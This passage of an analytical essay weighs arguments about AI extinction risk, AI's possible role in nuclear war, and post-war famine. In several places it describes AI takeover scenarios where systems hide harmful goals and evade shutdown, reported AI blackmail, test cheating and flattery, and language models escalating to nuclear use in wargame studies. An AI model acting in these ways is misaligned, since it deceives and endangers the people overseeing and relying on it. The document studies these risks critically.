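People who think the obstacles will not stop AI often argue by analogy that we can expect a chess champion to win without knowing the winning move. They give the same answer to RAND's route-by-route study of extinction. They are right that being unable to name the move is not evidence that the champion will lose, so a sceptic cannot argue that AI is harmless merely because no one can say how it would do harm. But a confident prediction that AI will defeat humanity needs much more support than this analogy provides.

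The comparison with chess assumes a known contest. Chess has fixed rules, both players see the whole board, and they begin with equal forces. In a different game, superior skill may count for less. No intelligence can beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because correct play guarantees at least a draw. A chess champion who started without a queen would still crush a beginner, but might lose to a good club player. In a conflict with humanity, an AI system might begin without an army, a mine or a power station of its own. Narayanan and Kapoor add that many real outcomes depend partly on chance, which no amount of thinking can remove. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are wrong about persuasion, an AI system would have a way to obtain the resources it lacked.

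Kraus quotes Yudkowsky and Soares, who liken humanity's fight against a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. But an AI system would first have to invent and build its weapons, which the modern army already has. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would learn far more than people do from existing data, rely on simulations, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus agrees that this might speed up research a great deal, but doubts that it would make the most exotic inventions easy, especially for a system only moderately better than people.

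The prediction also needs a track record to support it. Everyone expects the champion to win because the champion has beaten strong players hundreds of times. MIRI's nearest equivalent is the history of AI in other tasks. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) says that within a year Go programs went from never winning a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. It adds that AI spent little or no time at the level of top human experts in predicting protein structure. These cases are good evidence that AI does not stop improving when it reaches human level.

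Games are weaker evidence about a struggle for power. A Go program can play itself millions of times at almost no cost, and every game has a clear result. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast the few hours that AlphaZero, a program of this kind, needed to master chess with the more than two decades that developers spent on self-driving cars, where mistakes can kill. Mathematics resembles games because a computer can check a proof. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, an AI called Sable is able to solve the Riemann hypothesis, long one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and goes on to conquer the world. AI helped to prove the real hypothesis in November 2026, and the system did not then take over the world. A few weeks without a takeover prove little about later systems, but they do show that the ability to solve such a problem does not by itself bring power.

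Finally, the chess comparison assumes that the AI is trying to defeat us. A chess program on a phone can beat any human, yet it does nothing to stop its owner from closing the app, because its goals are limited to the game. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training a system to succeed also trains it to "want", in the sense that a chess program behaves as though it wants to keep its queen. A system with goals in the wider world might then treat its owner as an obstacle. That may be true, but it requires a separate argument about what training produces, which the chess comparison does not support.

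Even a correct prediction of defeat doesn't establish what happens to the loser, and *AI 2027* and Clymer's story end differently on this point. Kraus, like Buterin, also doubts that only one side would have advanced AI, since billions of other capable agents might exist by then. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those agents to side with one another, because people would not know how to keep any of them loyal.

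### One in thirty

The missing steps are harder to excuse when someone puts a figure on the danger. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates a 1 in 30 chance that engineered pandemics will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. That is more than 300 times his 1 in 10,000 estimate for natural pandemics. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, searched the relevant chapter for the argument behind the 1 in 30 estimate and concluded that there isn't one.

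Ord describes accidental releases from laboratories and concludes that even the most secure laboratories are not safe enough for research on germs that could cause a pandemic at least as bad as the 1918 influenza. Thorstad answers that nobody thinks another 1918 would end civilisation. The American government commissioned a study of such research in 2014, and the largest death toll modelled in its roughly thousand pages was 80 million, about 1 per cent of the people now alive. Ord also points to the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed 9,000 scientists. Thorstad quotes an expert who judged that the programme never produced a weapon that could change the outcome of even one battle.

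The rest of Ord's case concerns the spread of biotechnology to more people, some of whom may want to kill on a vast scale. He gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that carried out deadly chemical attacks and tried and failed to make a biological weapon. He then asks what will happen when such groups can create a global pandemic. Thorstad disputes that the cult wanted to destroy humanity. He also objects that a motive doesn't give a group the means to act on it, and that Ord's question is not an argument. Ord needs to show that advances in biology will let such a group bring about an existential catastrophe, and the chapter leaves that step out.

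Commenters on a copy of Thorstad's post found weaknesses in his case too. He had said that 10,000 repeats of the COVID-19 pandemic would not include one existential catastrophe. One commenter replied that COVID-19 killed far fewer than 5 per cent of those infected, and that the relevant question is how many of 10,000 varied pandemics would kill more than half. The same commenter added that amateur biology may be far more dangerous in 2085 than in 2023, and that nobody can have data about 2085 yet. Another said that vaccines and protective equipment will also improve, so the net effect is unclear. That commenter still thought Ord's figure was high.

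Thorstad shows that Ord's chapter does not derive the estimate, but not that the true chance is much lower. He says that most experts are deeply sceptical, but the post supports this with a handful of papers and quotations, not a survey, and some of those concern what terrorists can do today. The disagreement has continued now that AI is involved. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes informed people who still cannot agree on how much to worry, because no attack of the feared kind has happened.

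Estimates for AI as a whole are larger and no better grounded. Franzen reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Yudkowsky once told a journalist that the journalist had a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that such figures can differ so widely because forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a record of similar events nor an exact model. An insurer, by contrast, bases the chance of a car crash on millions of past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds of a hand.

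This counts equally against confident low estimates. A sceptic who puts the risk at one in a million has no record or model either, and Kraus adds that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. Forecasters can still break their estimates into steps, so that other people can see which ones they doubt.

### How steps and routes add up

Suppose that a route to catastrophe has six steps, and that each has a 50 per cent chance of happening once the previous ones have happened. These figures are invented. The chance that the route runs all the way to its end is

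0.5⁶ = 1/64 ≈ 1.6%

Each step has an even chance of happening, but the route as a whole is very unlikely because it requires every step. Adding detail can only lower the probability or leave it unchanged. "AI causes a catastrophe" must be at least as probable as "AI causes a catastrophe by provoking a war in 2031", because the war is only one way a catastrophe could happen. Many people think the second is more probable because the war is easier to picture, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

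Critics ask scenario writers for detail, but every added detail makes that particular story less likely to come true. A detailed story is more useful for checking whether each step could follow from the one before it than for predicting events.

A catastrophe needs only one route to succeed, however. If there were twenty routes like this one, all independent of one another, the chance that at least one ran to its end would be

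1 − (63/64)²⁰ ≈ 27%

Proving that one of the twenty scenarios was impossible would reduce the total probability only to about 26 per cent. To that extent, the reply is right that pointing out a flaw in one scenario misses the point.

But real routes are unlikely to be independent. Many of the stories about AI takeover require a system to develop harmful goals, hide them and get past the people who could shut it down. Suppose that all twenty routes share three of their six steps. The shared steps all happen one time in eight, and each route then has a one in eight chance of completing its remaining three, so the total is

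1/8 × [1 − (7/8)²⁰] ≈ 12%

Adding more routes could never raise the total probability above 12.5 per cent, because they would all depend on the same three steps. Cutting the chance of one shared step from 50 to 25 per cent would halve the total to about 6 per cent, while closing off one route would hardly change it. If most routes do pass through the same early steps, working on those steps achieves more than building a separate defence against each weapon.

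The results depend heavily on the invented figures. If each step had a 90 per cent chance of success instead of 50, a single route would succeed 53 per cent of the time, and at 10 per cent it would succeed once in a million. Both sides can also abuse the method. A believer can count five slight variations of one route as five routes, while a sceptic can divide one step into ten and give each a 50 per cent chance, although a system able to complete the first nine would probably complete the tenth. Such a system might also choose its route, avoid well-defended steps and try again after a failure, unless the failure had exposed it. The arithmetic doesn't measure how dangerous AI is, but it shows that a believer has to defend the size of each step and a sceptic has to say which steps would fail.

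### What would count against the theory?

Evidence about the individual steps is useful only if the theory allows some observations to count against it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory does not. The three have a stake in the question because they run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. They complain that the book's main chapter on misalignment contains a conversation between two aliens and scenes at an imaginary AI company, but almost no research on real systems. They ask for the theory's predictions about existing systems, not for an example of a murderous superintelligence, and say that if it makes no such predictions, no evidence could ever refute it.

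In an online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares offer as evidence six kinds of AI behaviour, including blackmail in tests, cheating on programming tasks, excessive flattery and drawing users into delusions. They say this is what one would expect if AI systems had alien drives that only mostly coincide with being helpful. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and flattery are thoroughly human, and that most chatbots rarely behave in these ways. This weakens the claim that the drives are alien, but it is less reassuring than it seems, because people with ordinary human motives have started wars and run death camps. A system far more capable than any person could therefore be dangerous without having alien drives.

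Barnett and colleagues also weaken their own charge that the theory is unfalsifiable. They say that it would most naturally predict AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely if ever catch them doing so. If that observation counts against the theory, the theory can be falsified. Their criticism of how its defenders respond is stronger. According to Barnett and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee that language models as able as today's would be so easy to make friendly, yet they maintain that their views were compatible with this all along.

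The defenders' response is at least consistent. Suppose that a harmless system behaves well 99 times in 100, and that a scheming system waiting for its chance does the same. Good behaviour then doesn't change the odds between them. Barnett and colleagues compare suspecting a well-behaved AI to suspecting that a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. People dismiss that suspicion without specific evidence because they have long experience of co-workers and know that poisoners are extremely rare. No one has such experience of superhuman AI, so the cookie example, like the chess comparison, relies on a track record that superhuman AI doesn't have. The defence also creates a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares. If both kinds of system would behave well, good behaviour is not evidence of danger either, and they need some other observation that would tell the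 two apart.

They also argue that engineers can experiment on a system too weak to kill everyone, but that their methods must then work on the first attempt with a system strong enough to do it. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp divide. They say Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but far too weak to conquer the world, and that AI systems will probably pass through a similar middle range, where people can observe problems and correct them. Kraus also finds that the book does not explain why the divide would be so sharp. Go programs overtook professionals quickly, which suggests that the middle range could be short, but it does not show that AI would gain the ability to overpower a society as quickly.

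A prediction about something unprecedented can still rest on evidence. In 1940 no atomic bomb had destroyed a city, but physicists had split uranium atoms in the laboratory and measured the energy released. Researchers can similarly test parts of the AI argument by checking whether models act differently when they appear to believe that nobody is watching, whether dangerous abilities arrive gradually or in jumps, and whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interests. Evidence about the later steps, in which weapons, disease or hunger kill vast numbers of people, comes mostly from outside AI research.

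## How could AI contribute to nuclear war?

The last steps of a nuclear pathway need less argument than those of most others, because nine states have or probably have nuclear weapons, and have plans for using them. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke report in a chapter on military AI and global catastrophe that the American war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the countries it targeted. Famine could kill many more. It is harder to explain how AI would make anyone more likely to launch nuclear weapons.

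### Who decides, and how

Nuclear command and control is the people, sensors, communications and procedures that a state uses to decide on and order the use of nuclear weapons. In outline, satellites and radars watch for missile launches, analysts judge what the sensors have picked up, and senior officers pass any warning to the political leader. If the leader orders a strike, crews check that the order is genuine and carry it out. The system must also stop anyone from using a weapon without permission. Details vary between countries. Britain, for example, keeps all its nuclear weapons at sea and controls them with systems that do not support conventional operations.

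The most obvious fear is that a state will let a machine launch its nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union came fairly close with its Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand. Once officers had switched it on during a crisis, Perimeter could launch the arsenal more or less automatically if its sensors detected signs of a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin, though it kept a small number of human operators. Some American commentators have called for an AI-supported version, but Maas and colleagues found few states seriously interested in automating launch, and senior American defence officials have ruled it out.

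AI could contribute to a nuclear war even if a person still gives the order to launch. It could produce a false warning, leave leaders less time to decide, make a state fear that its weapons are vulnerable, or spread false information during a crisis.

### A false warning that people trust

Suppose an AI system wrongly reports an attack, or wrongly advises that an ambiguous signal is probably a missile. Officers pass on the warning without checking it against other evidence. The leader believes it and orders retaliation before the supposed missiles can land. The crews obey, and the other country, now actually under attack, fires back.

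A warning system has made this kind of mistake without AI. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations were very bad because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner earlier that month. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the alarm was real. He reported a malfunction because he reasoned that an American attack would not begin with only five missiles, he knew the satellite system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. He was right. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the satellites' sensors.

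Petrov may not have prevented a nuclear war, though people often say he did. He had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might also have waited for radar confirmation. His decision was one safeguard that worked, but nobody can know whether the next one would have worked too.

Petrov's doubts were also good statistics. Imagine a warning system with these invented figures:

- The chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 10 million.
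- The system detects 99 per cent of real attacks.
- On a day without an attack, the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 10,000.

The alarm sounds. It is tempting to think that an attack is 99 per cent likely, but that figure is the chance of an alarm given an attack, and the officer needs the chance of an attack given an alarm:

P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 1/10,000,000) ÷ (0.99 × 1/10,000,000 + 1/10,000) ≈ 0.1%

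The warning system gives a false alarm about once every 27 years, but a real attack occurs only once in 27,000 years, so about 999 in every 1,000 alarms are false. A state that launched whenever the alarm sounded would probably start a nuclear war by mistake within a few decades.

A human check can help a great deal, but only if it adds information. Suppose an officer consults a separate source that confirms 99 per cent of real attacks and only 1 per cent of false alarms. If the source confirms the alarm, the chance of a real attack rises from 0.1 to about 9 per cent. Confirmation from a second source of the same quality would raise it to 91 per cent, if the two sources' errors were independent. An officer who just looks at the same screen and agrees with it leaves the chance at 0.1 per cent. Petrov could consult a different kind of sensor, and his reasoning about how America would attack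 did not depend on the satellites.

Even with better software, officers would need a second opinion on any alarm. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, there would be one about every 270 years, and each alarm would still have only a 1 per cent chance of being real. But most officers would never see the system make a mistake. Petrov distrusted his satellites partly because they were new. An officer whose system had worked perfectly for forty years might not ask for a second opinion.

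In a crisis, the chance of an attack and the chance of a false alarm can both rise. If officers think the chance of an attack that day is 1 in 1,000, the original alarm is about 91 per cent likely to be real, so it would be wrong to teach them that alarms are always false. But armed forces also move about and hold exercises in a crisis, which creates more signals that a system could misread. If the chance of a false alarm rose to 1 in 100 a day, the probability that the alarm was real would fall to about 9 per cent. Nobody has enough data to know these rates in a crisis, and an AI system trained mostly on peacetime data would have the same problem.

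The evidence that people trust machines too much comes mostly from outside nuclear forces. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after the battery's computer classified the jet as an enemy missile. The soldiers had very little time and accepted the classification. A president who receives a nuclear warning has more time and more advisers, so the case is evidence that people can act on a machine's error, but it doesn't show how often they would do so in a nuclear crisis.

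The main barriers are independent sensors, officers with authority to call an alarm false, direct lines between governments, and a leader willing to wait. Maas and colleagues warn that adding automated safeguards can increase the overall risk by making a system more complicated, harder to understand and easier to trust blindly.

### Less time to decide

These checks take time. If AI speeds up military operations, leaders might feel rushed, skip some of the checks and order a strike they would have rejected an hour later. Karim (2026), in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, reports that speakers at a forum in New York before a United Nations treaty conference gave this as a reason for urgency.

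Some evidence supports the beginning of this chain. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by its director, Daryl Kimball, quotes two commanders of American nuclear forces. In 2024 one said that advanced AI gives "decision advantage" and improves deterrence. In March 2026 his successor called AI and machine learning "integral" to the command's mission because they help it analyse vast streams of data. Kimball fears that the resulting speed will weaken human oversight of the key decisions and the plans behind them. The commanders' statements show that people who prepare information for leaders are using AI, but not that it has shortened the time leaders have to decide.

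AI could give leaders more time to decide how to respond to a warning of nuclear attack. A missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and AI does not make it faster. If software cut the analysis of a warning from ten minutes to two, the leader would gain eight minutes to think. The danger comes from how people use those minutes. They might check the warning again, or they might plan to act eight minutes earlier because they expect the other side to do the same.

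Much of the danger could come from what leaders believe about an enemy's AI. Maas and colleagues point out that an AI system could destabilise a crisis without being in use, if leaders believe that the enemy has one and that it leaves them no time. A government cannot easily disprove such a belief about itself without revealing how its systems work.

A state can reduce the pressure by not relying on a quick launch. If enough of its weapons would survive an attack, it can wait until warheads have exploded before deciding how to respond, and a false alarm will become clear when nothing lands. But a leader who believes the weapons are about to be destroyed would find it very hard to wait.

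### Fear of losing the ability to retaliate

States protect some of their nuclear weapons by hiding them on submarines or mobile land-based launchers. AI could make hiding them harder. Maas and colleagues suggest that better and cheaper underwater drones could track nuclear-armed submarines. Better image analysis might do the same for mobile launchers.

A state that fears losing its hidden weapons could keep them on higher alert, give more officers the authority to launch them, or plan to fire as soon as a warning arrives. Each of these makes a false alarm more dangerous. In a severe crisis, the state might even strike first to avoid losing its weapons before it could use them. Its rival might also strike first if it became confident that it could destroy all of those weapons.

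For that confidence to be justified, the rival would have to find nearly everything at once. Suppose that a state has ten missile submarines at sea and that an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding and sinking each one. If these chances are independent, the attacker gets all ten only

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

of the time. In the other 65 per cent, at least one submarine survives with enough warheads to destroy many cities. The figures are invented, and the assumption of independence favours the defender, because a new way of detecting one submarine might well work against all of them. If they stood or fell together, the attacker would succeed 90 per cent of the time. A state with only one submarine at sea would have no such safety in numbers.

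Maas and colleagues treat this danger as hypothetical and do not describe a system that can do the tracking. They also cite an argument that AI will struggle to identify nuclear targets such as mobile launchers, because developers cannot collect enough reliable images of them for training. Their chapter cites events only up to 2022. AI has improved greatly since then, so this obstacle may be smaller now, but better software would still need images of the targets to analyse.

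Technical difficulty is a good barrier to a successful first strike, but it does less to stop states from fearing one. An underwater drone that is only monitoring a submarine looks much like one preparing to attack it, and Maas and colleagues note that the drone's mere presence could be destabilising. Rivals could agree to keep such drones out of each other's patrol areas, but detecting violations would be difficult without watching the same waters.

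### False information reaching leaders

False information can start a nuclear dispute even when every warning system works. In December 2016, a website published an invented story in which Israel threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister believed it and publicly reminded Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry replied that the story was fictitious, and the exchange ended there.

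AI makes it easier to produce convincing text, pictures and recordings, so leaders may encounter more and better fabrications. A fabrication could lead to war if it reached a leader during a crisis, the leader believed it, and it changed the leader's view of what the enemy had done or was about to do. It could also lead to war indirectly, by convincing the public that an attack had occurred and making restraint look like weakness. Maas and colleagues use the term "catalytic escalation" for a nuclear war between two states that a third party has provoked. False information could also arise by accident, for example if a language model introduced an error while summarising intelligence reports.

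The Pakistani case is evidence that a false story can prompt a nuclear threat, but the episode was still far from a nuclear launch. No forces were about to fight, the threat described in the story was conditional, and a simple denial settled the matter. An invented story would be harder to correct during a war, when each side expects the other to lie.

Leaders also have their own sources, which are more useful against some lies than others. They can use radar and satellites to refute a claim that missiles are in the air, but these help much less against a false account of what a rival said in private or intends to do next week. To check such an account, a leader relies on diplomats, intelligence officers and direct contact with the other government, and has to be willing to believe them. AI could also help people check claims, so more fabrication would not necessarily leave leaders worse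 informed.

### Language models in simulated crises

No AI system is publicly known to have advised a leader in a real nuclear crisis, so researchers have turned to simulations. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the governments of invented countries. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), the models went through a 14-day crisis and chose from 27 actions that ranged from negotiating to starting a conflict. The models, which developers have long since replaced, tended to escalate suddenly and unpredictably, in rare cases as far as using nuclear weapons.

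Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate contest at King's College London with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The players led two invented nuclear superpowers. On every turn, both sides simultaneously assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an actual move, which could differ. The 30 possible moves ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a move with a more aggressive one and revealed this only to the side whose move it had changed.

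At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike in 76 per cent. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves. No model chose any of the eight moves that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly.

Full nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice. Payne attributes both GPT-5.2 cases to simulated accidents that made an already extreme move worse, although some of the paper's footnotes describe full nuclear war as GPT-5.2's own choice.

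GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The deadline was the turn on which the game ended, not a limit on how long the model could think. A model that was behind near the end faced certain defeat, so the result has more to do with the prospect of defeat than with having less time to think. Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so the effects of deadlines and scenarios can't be completely separated.

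A newer and much larger test had less alarming results. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios for *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, a joint project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI. They varied the country that the model was advising and some of the wording, then put each of the resulting 9,514 prompts to eight American and Chinese models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the half of the scenarios that concerned escalation in a crisis, every model recommended nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats far more often in these scenarios. Threats and use together ranged from 8 per cent of answers for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model.

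The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Payne's 95 per cent is a share of games and Jensen and colleagues' figure of under 2 per cent is a share of answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players choosing on each turn. If every choice carried a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it at least once. The rest of the gap probably comes from the design of Payne's game, which had a winner and a loser, an opponent who fought back, and in some scenarios a prompt telling the model that its opportunity might not come again.

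Neither study predicts what a government would do. Leaders fear for their lives and families, answer to allies and voters, and can stall, ask for more information or negotiate in secret. Jensen and colleagues left most of those options out of their multiple-choice questions. When they repeated a sample of the escalation questions with "None of the above" added, the models chose it 19 per cent of the time. They also did not put the questions to human experts, so they cannot say whether people would have been more cautious. One earlier study compared models with national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China that had no nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

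The simulations are better evidence about the risk of bad advice. In the benchmark, a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked only once might assume the model would always give the same answer. Models also chose nuclear threats or use more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 per cent). Jensen and colleagues note that some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

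Such advice could contribute to a war only if armed forces used a model for this kind of question, officers passed on its answer, and a leader followed it. Armed forces would also add their own instructions, documents and tools to the model, which could make it safer or more dangerous than the versions researchers tested. An easy precaution is to ask the model the same question many times with the options in a different order, and to show the leader how often the answer changed.

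### What governments have promised

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now said something similar, all but Israel and North Korea.

The wording of these promises matters because all four routes leave a human in charge of the final decision. A leader who ordered a strike because of a false alarm would still be keeping the American and Chinese promise. France and Britain have gone further by promising human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision. This promise could cover the analysis of a warning as well as the order to launch, depending on which actions count as critical and what involvement means. Even an officer who has thirty seconds to approve a computer's conclusion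 could count as involved.

In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution adopted on 1 December, the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, including those that use AI. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies to that effect and to report voluntarily on how they carry them out. The vote was 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, and the United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the opponents. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that no nuclear-armed state voted in favour, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained. Several governments thus did not support a demand that resembles their own stated policy.

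Not all of their reasons are on record. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American delegation's warning against "a global governance regime" for a critical technology, but the delegation was explaining its vote on a broader resolution about military AI. General Assembly resolutions do not bind states.

The positions have changed little since. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports that the UN launched an initiative on the subject in October 2026. At a UN conference on 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). New START, the last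 treaty that limited the American and Russian arsenals, had expired earlier in the year.

The promises are political statements with no inspections to verify them, and a government might one day see an advantage in breaking one. Payne cites experimental research suggesting that a nuclear threat can be more credible when an automated system backs it, because people have less power to call it off. To gain this advantage, a state would have to tell its rivals about the system, since a secret one could not deter them. But if a state merely let its analysts rely too heavily on software, it would have no reason to announce this and might not even notice.

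## How could AI lead to mass starvation?

If an AI error helped to start a nuclear war, hunger could kill more people than the explosions, including many in countries that took no part. Some writers also describe AI famines that need no war. Farms, power grids and transport might rely on the same software and fail together, or a machine economy might buy up the land, water and energy that people need to live. The evidence for these three claims differs greatly, though people often treat them as one. Researchers have modelled famine after a nuclear war in detail and have measured some of its steps. Food systems do depend on software and electricity, but no computer failure has come close to causing a famine. The idea that machines will outbid people for food is conjecture, though we can test parts of it with arithmetic.

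### Famine after a nuclear war

AI affects the risk of this famine only by changing the chance of war. Once cities burn, the later steps are the same whatever started the fires. Rain soon washes most smoke out of the lower atmosphere, but a very intense fire could push soot into the stratosphere, above the rain, where it could stay for years. The soot absorbs sunlight, which warms the air around it and lifts the soot higher, while the ground below gets less light and cools. Less water evaporates, less rain falls, and growing seasons become shorter.

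In *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war*, Robock, Xia and Mian (2026) describe a 2022 study that two of them conducted with other researchers. The study combined climate simulations with models of crops, fisheries and livestock to examine five possible wars between India and Pakistan and a much larger one between Russia and the United States and its allies.

| War | Weapons | Power of each (kilotons) | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths (millions) | People without food after two years (millions) |
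|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 100 | 15 | 5 | 27 | 255 |
| India–Pakistan | 250 | 15 | 16 | 52 | 926 |
| India–Pakistan | 250 | 50 | 27 | 97 | 1,426 |
| India–Pakistan | 250 | 100 | 37 | 127 | 2,081 |
| India–Pakistan | 500 | 100 | 47 | 164 | 2,512 |
| US and allies–Russia | 4,400 | 100 | 150 | 360 | 5,341 |

In the smallest war, cropland cools by up to 1.5°C and crops yield 7 per cent fewer calories over the first five years, a bigger drop than any since records began in 1961. In the largest, cropland cools by almost 15°C, and crop production is about 90 per cent lower in the third or fourth year.

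The figures in the last column depend heavily on how people behave. The researchers assumed that international food trade stops, that people eat all stored food in the first year, and that half of the grain normally fed to animals goes to people. They then allotted each country's food to as many of its people as it could sustain at 1,911 kilocalories each a day, and counted the rest as starving.

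The starvation predicted after the smallest war results mostly from the assumption that countries stop trading food. In that scenario, the world has 13.5 per cent more calories available than in 2010 because people eat so much of the animal feed, but 255 million people still go without food. Trade matters much less after the largest war, when available calories fall by 77 per cent and even perfect sharing could not feed everyone.

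Robock and colleagues now put famine deaths from the largest war at about 6 billion. Applying the earlier proportions to today's population instead of 2010's would give roughly the same increase. They think current models probably understate the harm, because the models leave out damage to transport and losses of fertiliser, seeds and labour. But the 2022 study also left out things that would help, such as hardier crops, greenhouses and foods that need no sunlight.

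Researchers disagree most about the soot. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, lists fires and their emissions among the most uncertain steps, along with the human response. Researchers know little about how rubble burns or how much fuel a modern city contains. The review's scenario for a large war uses 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as the 2022 study. According to the review, a country is more likely to fire about half of its arsenal than all of it.

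According to Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly expected severe cooling after a nuclear war, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons mostly have not. Ross argues that the laboratories have an interest in keeping a nuclear first strike credible. That is a good reason to check their calculations, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Many of the scientists who expect severe cooling also have an interest in the answer, because they want disarmament.

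Published estimates of the likelihood of nuclear winter range from impossible to guaranteed, and the research on both sides is hard to check. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn, 2026) reports that outsiders cannot easily get the data and code behind a prominent sceptical study from Los Alamos. Much of the research that predicts famine comes from a small group and relies on the same few simulations.

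Forest fires have partly tested the models. Smoke from huge fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 rose high into the stratosphere and lasted for months, as the models predict, which confirms that sunlight can lift smoke. But those fires produced at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot each, 250 times less than the smallest war in the table, so they don't show that a burning city would send up enough smoke.

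Penn State scientists simulated maize at 38,572 locations and found that world production would fall by 7 per cent after a regional nuclear war and by 80 per cent after a global one, PreventionWeb reports. For *Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter*, Blouin, Abrams and colleagues (2026) grew real plants in chambers that imitated the expected light and cold. Wheat, canola and potatoes gave usable yields in tropical conditions. In temperate conditions, the wheat stems collapsed under their own weight, which crop models had not predicted. These results suggest that moving crops towards the equator could help, but that yield estimates for the temperate regions that now grow much of the world's wheat may be unreliable.

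How many people would die also depends on how governments responded. According to research Jehn cites, many of the famine deaths, perhaps all, could be prevented if trade continued and farmers and factories adapted quickly. Possible measures include moving crops, growing seaweed, and producing protein from microbes in tanks. *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter*, a post on an effective altruism website, makes a similar argument for all but the most severe cases, because people now waste much of what they grow or feed it to animals.

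That shows what is physically possible after a war, but not what frightened governments would do. During the 2007–08 rice crisis, export bans spread from country to country after a far smaller shock. Jehn, who had extensive help with the overview from an organisation that studies emergency foods, acknowledges that hardly anyone has worked out how trade could survive a nuclear war. A UN panel is due to report on these questions in 2027, according to the UN disarmament office (UNODA) page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

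### Food systems that share software and power

Farmers use AI to recognise plant diseases in photographs, predict harvests, decide how much to irrigate and steer machinery. These tools could do a lot of good, since about 2 billion people lack reliable access to food. But many farms could come to depend on the same few systems. When farmers make their own decisions, a mistake usually affects only one farm, but if thousands of farms plant the same variety and follow the same software, a faulty model or a badly calibrated sensor could make them all over-fertilise at once and damage their soil.

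To see how large such an error would have to be, suppose that farms growing a quarter of the world's crops all follow one faulty system and lose 28 per cent of their harvest. World production would fall by

0.25 × 0.28 = 7%

which matches the smallest nuclear war in the table, although the war's effects would last for years. No single farm program has anything like that reach today, as far as anyone has shown. A fault would also have to go unnoticed until it was too late to replant, in every region at once, even though the two hemispheres harvest at different times.

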